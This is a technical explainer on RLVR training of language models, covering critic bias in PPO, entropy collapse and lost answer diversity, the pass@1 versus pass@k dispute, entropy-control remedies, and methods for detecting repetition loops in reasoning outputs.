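Unlike GRPO, PPO uses a critic to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer, and these estimates are another possible source of error. PPO usually calculates advantages from a mixture of the final reward and the critic's estimates, controlled by a setting called λ. The direct influence of the final reward is multiplied by λ for each token further from the end. With λ = 0.95, it falls to 0.6% at 100 tokens before the end and practically zero at 1,000. In a long answer, the advantages of most tokens therefore depend almost entirely on how the critic's estimates change from one token to the next.

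If the critic starts with random weights, these changes are meaningless at first. A critic copied from a reward model can also be inaccurate, because reward models usually learn to score finished answers and may give low scores to unfinished ones. Either way, the first updates can change the policy in ways that have little to do with correctness.

One remedy is to train the critic on answers from the initial model before updating the policy. Another is to set λ to 1, so that the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate. A bad estimate then makes the update noisier but does not bias it, because score vectors average to zero.

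### Early and late failures

A badly initialised critic does most of its harm in the first updates. An imprecise output layer can prevent progress from the start, as it did in MiniMax-M1, and a sampler with outdated weights can ruin a run within a few dozen steps. A step that is too large can lower accuracy at any time, though Suk and Duan's theory suggests that the danger increases as answers get longer. Numerical mismatch usually takes hundreds of steps to cause a visible decline. Garbled endings appeared late in each of MiniMax-M1's length stages.

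The cause of a late decline can be present from the start of training. In the VeXact experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K for 10 steps and checked whether each update had changed the probabilities of the sampled tokens in the intended direction. They found that 17.3% of the changes went the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because tokens share parameters, so an update for one can easily affect another. Researchers can therefore detect a mismatch in a short trial run by comparing the two programs' probabilities directly, even when the reward curve still looks normal.

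## Why answers become less varied

With a 0/1 reward, a model that always gives the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that can find ten different correct solutions. The reward does not favor keeping the other nine, and in many runs they become rarer. Samples for the same question grow more alike, policy entropy falls, and repeated attempts solve fewer additional questions than before.

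### From a binary reward to memorized answers

Dymetman explains this loss of variety in four steps, which differ in how well he supports them:

1. **Proved:** every policy that gives only correct answers has the same average reward, 1.
2. **Proved:** a KL penalty breaks the tie. As its strength β approaches zero, the best possible policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the starting model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.
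3. **Proved for some models and checkers:** the trained model may be unable to represent the filtered model, whatever its weights.
4. **Qualitative:** in that case, a weak penalty pushes the model toward a few memorized answers.

One of Dymetman's examples has five possible answers, with starting probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The first three are correct. The filtered model gives them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%, and its divergence from the starting model is −log 0.5 = 0.69 nats, the minimum for a policy that is always right. A policy that always gives the first answer is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30 nats, so the penalty favors the filtered model.

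That preference is very weak when β is small. At β = 0.001, the two penalties differ by only 0.0016, so a gain of 0.16 percentage points in accuracy would outweigh it. Dymetman also compares two imperfect policies. One is right 93% of the time and divides its correct answers as the filtered model does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. By the formula, the second, less varied policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

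The filtered model can be hard to represent because a language model writes one token at a time. To match it exactly, the language model would have to compute, at every token, how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier, since the model only has to make each token of that answer likely. Dymetman infers that the most accurate policies a model can reach are usually narrow. No one has proved this for a large language model and a mathematics checker.

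### A three-token example

Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, which is true of nine. The starting model is correct about 35% of the time and has an entropy of about 3.1 nats over whole sequences. The trained model's one limitation is that its choice of third token can depend on the second but not the first.

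| β | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, while the trained model gives them almost none. The same pattern appeared with eight different random starting models.

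The same restricted class contains policies much closer to the filtered model. One has a divergence of 1.0 nats, measured from the filtered model, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. It preserves variety but loses a great deal of accuracy, and is right only 39% of the time.

The handicap explains only part of the collapse. A policy in this class that is always right can produce at most three different sequences, because each second token can then follow only one first token. Its entropy therefore can't exceed log 3, or 1.10. A policy that picks 0, 1 or 2 and repeats it is always right, and if it picks them in the starting model's proportions, it has a lower KL penalty than a policy that always writes 000. Three sequences therefore score higher than one under the objective at every β, so the last stage of the collapse must come from the path that gradient ascent takes. Consistent with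 this, Dymetman found that a model without the handicap also collapses when the penalty is weak. Starting it from the solution for a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

### How common answers crowd out rare ones

Many recipes set β to zero, so the objective doesn't favor one correct policy over another, but the updates still favor some correct answers over others. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for each answer and gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 3% of the time, and 67 different wrong answers 1% of the time each. A small step along the exact gradient of accuracy raises A's log-probability by 0.14 times the step size and lowers B's by 0.04 times the step size.

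This happens because each correct answer's score rises in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, so A's score rises ten times as fast as B's, and all the probabilities must still add up to 1. Accuracy improves even though B, a correct answer, becomes less likely. If the wrong answers were all the same, B would also become more likely, but by less than A.

Sampling puts B at a further disadvantage because a group of eight answers has a 78% chance of not containing B, in which case the update doesn't directly reinforce it. Larger groups would include B more often, but they would not remove A's advantage in the average update.

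### The relation between entropy and accuracy

The best-known evidence from language models comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. In each round, they sampled eight answers to each of 512 questions, and they used a batch size of 256. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, and more than 90% of each had come by update 800.

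They found that accuracy *R* and entropy *H* followed a simple curve,

$$R = b - a\,e^{H}$$

where a and b depend on the model and the data. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. For instance, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, a model with an entropy of 0.3 has an accuracy of 32.5% and a ceiling of 50%. Losing 73% of that entropy would bring accuracy to 45.8%, which is 76% of the possible gain.

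Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training runs for Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 steps of the same runs with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms gave the same curve. But Cui and colleagues limit the claim to training without measures that control entropy, and they note that patterns differed in other studies.

The fit does not show that a model has to give up entropy to gain accuracy. Both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy, and found that it can. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy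 on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 34.0%. In the run without the bonus, accuracy reached 31.4% and entropy fell to 0.02.

### Which updates reduce entropy

At a single position in the text, a small update changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi,\ \Delta z)$$

where π is a token's probability, Δz is the change in its score, and the covariance is an average over the vocabulary weighted by π. Entropy falls when the update raises the scores of tokens that are already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.325. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy to 0.306, while raising the unlikely token's score by the same amount increases it to 0.345.

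Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training, which explains the steady fall in entropy. Yu, Li and Wu later compared six algorithms in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026). Excluding one failed run, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of the intervals between checkpoints.

Researchers explain the loss of variety in different ways. Jin and colleagues attribute it to training on tokens with positive advantages. Sampling mostly draws likely tokens, so rewarding the sampled tokens concentrates probability further, while penalizing them spreads it out. When they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, entropy ended at 0.015. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or below left it at 0.88, more than twice its starting value.

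Cui and colleagues attribute the loss of variety more narrowly to tokens that are both rewarded and already likely, which the model has largely mastered. The formula supports this narrower account, because rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy. Penalizing an unlikely token also lowers entropy, so positive advantages can't be the whole cause. Still, the two accounts match for most tokens, since most rewarded tokens are already likely.

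A similar explanation applies to whole questions. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues that links lost diversity to continued training on questions the model already answers well. In GRPO, such questions can have this effect only while the model still sometimes gets them wrong.

### When falling entropy is harmless

A model can lose variety in its wording, its final answers or its solution strategies. Two solutions to a quadratic equation may differ only in wording, or they may reach the same final answer by different strategies, such as factoring and the quadratic formula. For a question with one right answer, a more accurate model necessarily gives less varied final answers. Losing a strategy is more serious, because another question may require it.

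Yu and colleagues separate the harmless and harmful parts by splitting the entropy of whole responses:

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that a response is correct, h(p) is the uncertainty about whether it will be correct, and the other two entropies measure variety among correct responses and among wrong ones. Suppose a model can write two equally likely correct responses and 32 equally likely wrong ones.

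| State of the model | Success | Correct responses | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2 | 2.77 |
| After removing most errors | 95% | 2 | 1.03 |
| After losing a correct response | 50% | 1 | 2.43 |

Removing errors lowers entropy by 63% without reducing the variety of correct responses, while losing half of the correct responses lowers it by only 12%. The size of the drop in entropy is therefore a poor measure of how much variety among correct responses has been lost.

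To see which kind of variety disappears in practice, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, with eight answers per problem. In all 12 trained models, entropy per token was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones, so average entropy falls when a model makes fewer errors, even if nothing else changes. One algorithm, GTPO, pushed entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its models scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500 at the end of training. However, the number of distinct strategies among correct responses shrank somewhat in every trained model for which they could report it. They ran each set-up only once, and they describe the link between this loss of strategies and pass@64 as exploratory.

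*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a drop in entropy that looks harmless. In two GRPO runs on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter model and 256 answers per step, entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in 120 steps and then stayed there. Accuracy rose from 21–23% to 47–50% over 200 steps. One run improved until the last step, while the other peaked at step 150 and then lost about three points.

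*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy fell along with entropy. A Qwen model given 5.8 passes of supervised fine-tuning started with almost no entropy. Between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO, its entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005, pass@1 from 8.5% to 2.0%, and pass@10 from 52.7% to 17.6%. The paper attributes the decline to a cycle in which low entropy leads to uniform groups, which provide no signal for recovery.

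Lower accuracy, however, can explain nearly all of the fall in pass@10, so the figures do not show a loss of variety. If every question had the average success rate, pass@10 would have fallen from 59% to 18%, close to what happened. Uniform groups can explain why the model was slow to recover, but not why its accuracy dropped.

### The dispute over pass@1 and pass@k

If training removes correct answers, pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose a model solves each question 10% of the time, so pass@1 is 10% and pass@64 is 99.9%. After training, it solves half of the questions 60% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Pass@1 triples to 30%, but pass@64 falls to 53%.

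Yue and colleagues started the debate in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that RLVR mainly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already reach, and that it can reduce coverage, the number of questions the model solves within many attempts. Dymetman notes that coverage sometimes falls below that of the model before RLVR.

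Jin and colleagues' results are more mixed. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training on mathematics and after training with different numbers of GRPO updates per batch of answers.

| Benchmark | Before | One update per batch | Four updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 60.0 | 28.8 / 63.3 | 31.4 / 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.8 / 33.3 | 14.7 / 50.0 | 14.9 / 56.7 |
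| MATH-500 | 43.8 / 95.6 | 78.1 / 96.8 | 72.1 / 90.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 / 92.5 | 64.4 / 97.5 | 75.4 / 90.0 |
| Minerva | 14.4 / 60.3 | 34.6 / 64.3 | 31.1 / 55.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.6 / 30.2 | 7.9 / 33.5 | 12.4 / 34.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 22.7 / 80.5 | 30.2 / 72.9 | 29.8 / 70.4 |

With one update per batch, pass@64 rose on six of the seven benchmarks. With four updates, it fell on four benchmarks, although pass@1 was still far above its starting value on every benchmark. Some of these differences are tiny, since one question is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. The losses on MATH-500 and Minerva are more convincing because those benchmarks have hundreds of questions. RLVR can therefore lower pass@k but does not always do so, and reusing each batch too often seems to increase the risk.

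Other researchers question what pass@k measures. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that many of the base model's successes on AIME come from flawed reasoning, so losing them may not mean losing ability. The starting point also matters, since pass@32 fell in Bansal and colleagues' experiments only when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues accept that a ceiling exists when entropy runs out, but attribute it to how entropy falls in language models rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

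These replies weaken the general claim that RLVR can't extend what a model can solve. They don't explain the decline on IFEval, where flawed reasoning is not the issue. That decline looks more like a side effect of training only on mathematics.

### Strategy collapse and a warning index

Huang and colleagues connect the loss of variety to sudden falls in accuracy late in training. They define two answers as sharing a *strategy* if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and if both respond similarly to updates on the rest of the sampled answers. On MATH-500, correct answers that used the same solution method were much more strongly linked in this way than those that used different methods.

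Their explanation combines two theorems. According to one, GRPO, DAPO and a related algorithm named GSPO concentrate nearly all of a question's probability on a single strategy, provided that steps are small and answers long. The other gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy. Apart from a small correction, this minimum is proportional to

$$m\,N^{P}$$

where N is the number of test questions, P is accuracy, and m is the smallest number of strategies the model initially has for any question. Huang and colleagues conclude that training removes strategies until the model can no longer sustain its accuracy.

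This conclusion seems to go further than the second theorem supports. The theorem leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many strategies a particular model needs. For 500 questions, four initial strategies each and 70% accuracy, the expression gives about 310 strategies, fewer than one per question. A model with one reliable method for every question can be perfectly accurate, as in the first step of Dymetman's argument. Concentration on one strategy may accompany a collapse, or make a model less able to recover from one, but it need not reduce accuracy by itself.

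Tracking strategies directly during training is impractical, so Huang and colleagues propose the *Mirrored Entanglement Index* (MEI). For each of the G answers in a group, let v_i be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. Then

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i v_i \right\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. Huang and colleagues set the alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level they measured on two untrained Qwen models. This alarm is so sensitive that, for 16 answers with gradients of equal length, an average cosine similarity of about 0.0009 is enough to reach the threshold. In the GRPO run they plot, the index passed the threshold early in training and surged much later, shortly before accuracy collapsed.

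The index rose before collapses in several algorithms and in both Qwen and Phi models. GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, was an exception to the predicted link between concentration and collapse. Huang and colleagues point out that their second theorem does not cover GPQA, because its questions share the same few answers. The exception still shows that a high index indicates concentration but does not prove that accuracy will fall.

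One proposed remedy is Mesh Learning. Another language model writes four hints for each training question, each for a different method, and the trained model answers under each hint. A term added to the training objective holds back strategies that are growing faster than the others. With 16 answers per question, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on AIME 2026 under Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% under the best standard method. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gain was from 10.0% to 13.3%. The hints alone brought little or no improvement, which suggests that balancing the strategies matters more than providing them.

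### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies act on the updates that lower entropy:

- **Clipping changes.** DAPO's higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability. Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, removes the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens with high covariance, and their KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance.
- **Reweighting.** Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens with positive advantages when entropy falls below a target and increase it when entropy is above the target.
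- **Entropy bonuses.** These add entropy to the objective. A fixed bonus is hard to set, because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy shoot up, so Jin and colleagues used one that adapts to the current entropy.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@1 and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Final entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
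|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.19 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.02 | 45.5 | 71.0 |

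The remedies hardly affect pass@1, which varies by about two points. However, pass@64 is two to five points higher in the runs that kept entropy well above zero. Keeping entropy higher still brought no further gain. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which restores part of the gradient that clipping removes, reports a similar pattern. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse when entropy fell too fast, but a 7-billion-parameter model did not clearly improve when entropy rose steadily. The best results came from keeping entropy fairly stable.

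The last row of the table shows that a method's name can mislead. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes adding an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploratory reasoning. When Jin and colleagues tested this kind of method, entropy fell as low as in plain GRPO, but pass@1 was among the highest.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page on Cui and colleagues' methods in the training library's documentation, reports larger gains. KL-Cov raised the average across seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. The benefit may grow with model size, but the other comparisons included no model as large as 32B. Controlling entropy also does not guarantee stability. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of six algorithms at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at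 step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000.

A different approach is to change the objective to reward coverage of the correct answers. The usual KL divergence can't measure how far a policy is from the filtered model, because it is infinite if the policy gives any wrong answer a positive probability. Dymetman recommends reversing its direction. The resulting forward divergence averages log(p*/π) over the filtered model's answers, where p* is the filtered model's probability and π is the policy's. An answer with a probability of 10% in the filtered model and 0.1% in the policy adds 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 nats, so the objective penalizes a policy for abandoning a correct answer.

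Estimating this divergence requires samples from the filtered model. The simplest way to get them is to sample the starting model and keep the correct answers, which takes about 100 attempts per correct answer at a 1% success rate. Kruszewski and colleagues tested a range of divergences between the forward and reverse directions. Those closer to the forward divergence preserved more diversity, with some loss of accuracy. MaxRL, which also rewards coverage, raised pass@k too.

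## How repetition is measured and handled

Loss of variety can also appear within a single response. If entropy is low and the most likely continuation of a passage is the same passage again, the model repeats it until the response reaches the length limit. These responses are among the most compute-intensive in a batch and usually receive no reward.

### What counts as a loop

A *repetition loop* is output that keeps repeating the same or nearly the same text without adding anything the solution needs. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes number loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

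A practical test for a loop is whether every pass but the first can be deleted without losing any of the solution. Rechecking is not a loop if it can change the outcome, for example by substituting the answer back into an equation or running the same code on new input. Restating an equation is not a loop if the next line is new, and a very long response is not a loop if its later parts contain new work.

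A loop can also follow a correct answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that Phi-4-reasoning often presented a correct answer to a problem and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. This may be why the model looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, unlike the others they tested.

### Why models start repeating

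Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose responses it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the researchers attribute the difference to errors in learning.

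They propose two mechanisms. In the first, the next useful step is hard to identify, while an easy step, such as restating the problem, is always available. Suppose the training texts take the useful step 70% of the time and restate the problem 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it fits the data best by giving each a probability of 14%. Restating the problem is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding always chooses it. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to sum to 1, so the model restates the problem 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.

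A small Transformer trained to find its way through graphs with five branches behaved this way, and its greedy accuracy was 5.5%, below the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. Raising the temperature reduced the looping but did not teach the model which branch was right. In a variant whose training examples also explored other branches, the model's responses at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

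In the second mechanism, the model moves forward but keeps making the same mistake. The researchers trained the Transformer on examples that chose evenly among the five branches. Small errors made it favor one branch, and that branch stayed ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits. Accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% with sampling at higher temperatures. Training on examples that slightly favored untried branches eliminated the greedy loops.

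These greedy loop rates overstate how often models loop during RLVR, which usually samples at a temperature of about 1, where most of the loops disappear. Looping probably becomes more likely when entropy collapses, because sampling at temperature 1 then differs little from greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily reduce greedy looping. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of responses, and a version with a little additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

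How often a model loops also depends on the task. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as computing square roots to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of these problems but on only 7% of those in AIME 2025. Models without reasoning training produced number loops about as often as reasoning models did, but hardly any statement loops.

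Shortly before a statement loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent, and the model paid more attention to earlier occurrences of them. Duan and colleagues treat this as a trigger for the loop, but a model that is stuck would write such words anyway, so comparing looping with normal responses can't establish which causes which.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Repeated text makes further repetition more likely. Duan and colleagues found that the models they studied attend mainly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetitions, the model bases its next prediction on little else. Entropy drops to almost zero, and the model's internal activations at the same word become nearly identical from one repetition to the next. A linear classifier using these activations could distinguish looping from normal text with more than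 99% accuracy.

Pipis and colleagues showed that very little training data can produce this effect. When they made 0.1% of the small Transformer's training examples endless loops, the probability of starting over climbed toward 1 once a response had begun to loop. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Repetitive pages in pretraining data could have the same effect on a large model, though the experiment did not test that.

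The repeated text does not make every model keep repeating, however. The researchers cut off a response from OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop, then had that model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue it five times with greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time, while QwQ-32B never did.

### The share of repeated phrases

An *n-gram* is a sequence of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The simplest detector measures what share of a text's n-grams are repeats:

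$$\text{repetition ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"Wait let me check", written three times in a row, has 12 words and therefore ten 3-grams. Only four are distinct ("wait let me", "let me check", "me check wait" and "check wait let"), so the ratio is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

Valid reasoning can score just as high. Suppose a model looks for the smallest positive *n* for which n + 7 is divisible by 13. It writes "if n = 1 then n + 7 is not divisible by 13", then the same line for 2, 3, 4 and 5, before finding that 6 works. Counting each symbol as a word, the five failed cases contain 63 3-grams, of which 25 are distinct, so the ratio is again 0.60. A paraphrased loop can go undetected. "Wait let me check that, hold on I should verify it, perhaps I ought to look again" states the same intention three times, but its 15 3-grams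 are all different, so the ratio is 0.

The table adds a second measure, the longest sequence of words that occurs more than once, as a share of the passage.

| Passage | Repeated 3-grams | Longest repeat |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait let me check", three times | 60% | 67% |
| Five failed cases | 60% | 18% |
| Paraphrased loop | 0% | 6% |

The n-gram ratio takes little compute, since a program needs only one pass over the text and a table of the n-grams found so far. But the ratio tends to rise with length because common phrases recur in any long text, so a threshold that suits 500-token answers will flag many sound answers of 20,000 tokens.

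Pipis and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts a response as looping if any 30-gram appears at least 20 times. When they relaxed this to a 10-gram appearing 10 times, the share of responses flagged as loops rose from 30% to 84% for OpenThinker3-1.5B and from 4% to 49% for QwQ-32B. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as responses that kept using the same algebraic expression.

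The strict rule misses loops with a long cycle. If the n-grams are counted in tokens, a model repeating a 1,500-token block must generate more than 28,000 tokens before any 30-gram in the block has appeared 20 times. The rule would also miss most of a loop that Pipis and colleagues describe from an AIME problem about divisibility by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the same mistake several times in different words.

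For number loops, Duan and colleagues multiply the length of the repeating unit by the number of consecutive repetitions and set the limit at 500 tokens. With one token per digit, the cycle 142857 in the decimal expansion of 1/7 would have to occur 84 times to exceed this limit. The threshold works on LoopBench because no problem there asks for more than 500 digits, but it would flag a correct answer to a request for 600 digits of 1/7 as a loop.

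### Longest repeats and returning blocks

The length of the longest repeated substring distinguishes the verbatim loop from the case search in the table, because the changing value of *n* breaks up the repeats in the case search. Xin and colleagues used a measure of this kind to track repetition early in training and found that it fell sharply within 15 steps. A program can find the longest repeat in time roughly proportional to the length of the text by using a data structure that indexes every suffix of the text.

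The definition of the repetition measure has to specify whether the two occurrences of the longest repeat may overlap. When "wait let me check" is written three times, the first eight of the twelve words equal the last eight, which gives the 67% in the table. Without overlap, the longest repeat is four words, or 33%. The measure gives a high score to a response that copies a long problem statement once. It gives a low score to a loop with a counter in it ("attempt 14", "attempt 15"), because the changing number limits each repeat to one pass through the loop.

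Another approach is to check during generation whether the latest block of text has occurred before. The program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each block of, say, 50 tokens and looks up each new fingerprint among those stored, which takes a small, fixed amount of work per token. It can detect a 1,500-token cycle on the second pass, far sooner than the rule of 20 repetitions. To avoid flagging quotations and restated equations, it should report a loop only after several blocks have recurred in the same order more than once. Like the other text-matching methods, it misses paraphrases.

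### Compressibility

Compression programs such as zlib replace repeated text with short references to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary text. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, take the last 10,000 characters of a response and divide their original size by their compressed size. They count the response as repetitive if it is long enough and the ratio exceeds 10.

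A 200-character sentence repeated 50 times compresses to roughly 200 bytes, a ratio of about 50. The compression ratio can detect repeated phrases of any length up to a limit, and it tolerates small variations better than exact matching does. It is also fast enough to compute for every response.

The threshold requires the tail to be almost entirely repetitive. If ordinary text compresses to 40% of its size, 2,500 characters of it take up 1,000 bytes, the most that a ratio of 10 allows for a 10,000-character tail. The detector therefore misses a loop that fills only the last 5,000 characters, and a loop whose repeating block is much longer than 2,500. It also skips every response shorter than 10,000 characters. It could wrongly flag a search through 200 cases in identical wording, even though every case is necessary.

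### Long runs of near-certain tokens

*MiniMax-M1* reports that complex prompts could lead to extremely long, repetitive responses whose large gradients threatened the stability of training. String matching did not work well because the repetition took too many forms. However, the probability of each token rose steeply once a loop had begun, so the system stops a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each have a probability above 0.99.

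The rule adds almost no computation, because the sampler already computes the probabilities and only has to keep a count. It also saves generation time. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, if a loop becomes near-certain at token 5,000, the rule ends it at token 8,000 instead of letting it run to the limit.

Healthy text should almost never trigger the rule. If 99% of tokens had a probability above 0.99 and each was independent of the others, the chance of 3,000 such tokens in a row from a given starting point would be less than one in a trillion. But if entropy has collapsed and 99.9% of tokens are above 0.99, the chance is 5%, so the rule is less reliable in the training runs where monitoring matters most. Reproducing a long file word for word could also trigger it.

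A single uncertain token resets the count, so the rule misses paraphrased loops and verbatim loops in which one word stays uncertain on each pass. It is also of little use with short responses, and could hardly ever take effect under the 3,072-token limit in Xin and colleagues' experiments. MiniMax-M1's developers report that the rule prevented instability and sped up generation, but they give no results for a run without it.

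### Truncation as a stand-in

The *truncation rate* is the share of responses that stop because they reach the length limit. Most training software can log it without analyzing the text, so it is a convenient but imperfect measure of looping.

Luo and colleagues' experiments show why the truncation rate is a poor substitute for a direct measure of repetition. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model scores each token, so the reward is not binary. Early in training, the truncation rate was about 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter student and 23% for two 7-billion-parameter students, but their repetition rate by the zlib test was close to zero, because most truncated responses were long rather than repetitive. Then, within about 30 steps, the truncation rate rose to nearly 100% and the repetition rate to between 30% and 60%, as accuracy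 on MATH-500 dropped.

Even after this change, a large share of the truncated responses did not count as repetitive, either because they contained no loop or because the loop filled too little of the tail. The truncation rate may also fall while looping becomes more common, if an early cut-off stops repetitive responses and the software logs them separately. A sudden rise in the truncation rate is still a good reason to run one of the other detectors on the truncated responses.

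### A warning before the words repeat

In Duan and colleagues' statement loops, the meaning started to repeat before the wording did. They grouped sentences by the model's internal activations and found that the same groups recurred while the sentences still differed. They used this to build an early-warning system. A linear classifier gives each new sentence a score x, which is higher when the activations resemble those in a loop. The system then keeps a running total,

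$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

where r is the typical score in normal responses. Suppose r is 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 1.5. A single sentence with a score of 1.5 raises the total only to 1.3, which drains away if the next scores are low. A series of sentences with scores of 0.5 adds 0.3 each time and passes the threshold at the sixth. To avoid reacting to brief spikes, the system sounds the alarm only if the total stays above the threshold for several sentences.

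On eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text repeated. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. When it did not require several sentences, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

Those rates make the detector unsuitable for stopping responses automatically. The test sets contained about as many loops as normal responses, but loops are much rarer in most training. If 5% of responses loop, and the detector catches 76% of those and flags 28% of the rest, only one alarm in eight is correct. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which ordinary sampling software may not provide.

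### What a correctness reward does by itself

A binary reward discourages loops without any detector, because a response that loops until the length limit never gives a final answer and so earns 0. Suppose a quarter of the responses to a question loop and the rest are right 60% of the time, so overall accuracy is 45%. In GRPO, each looping response then has an advantage of −0.90, and the others average +0.30.

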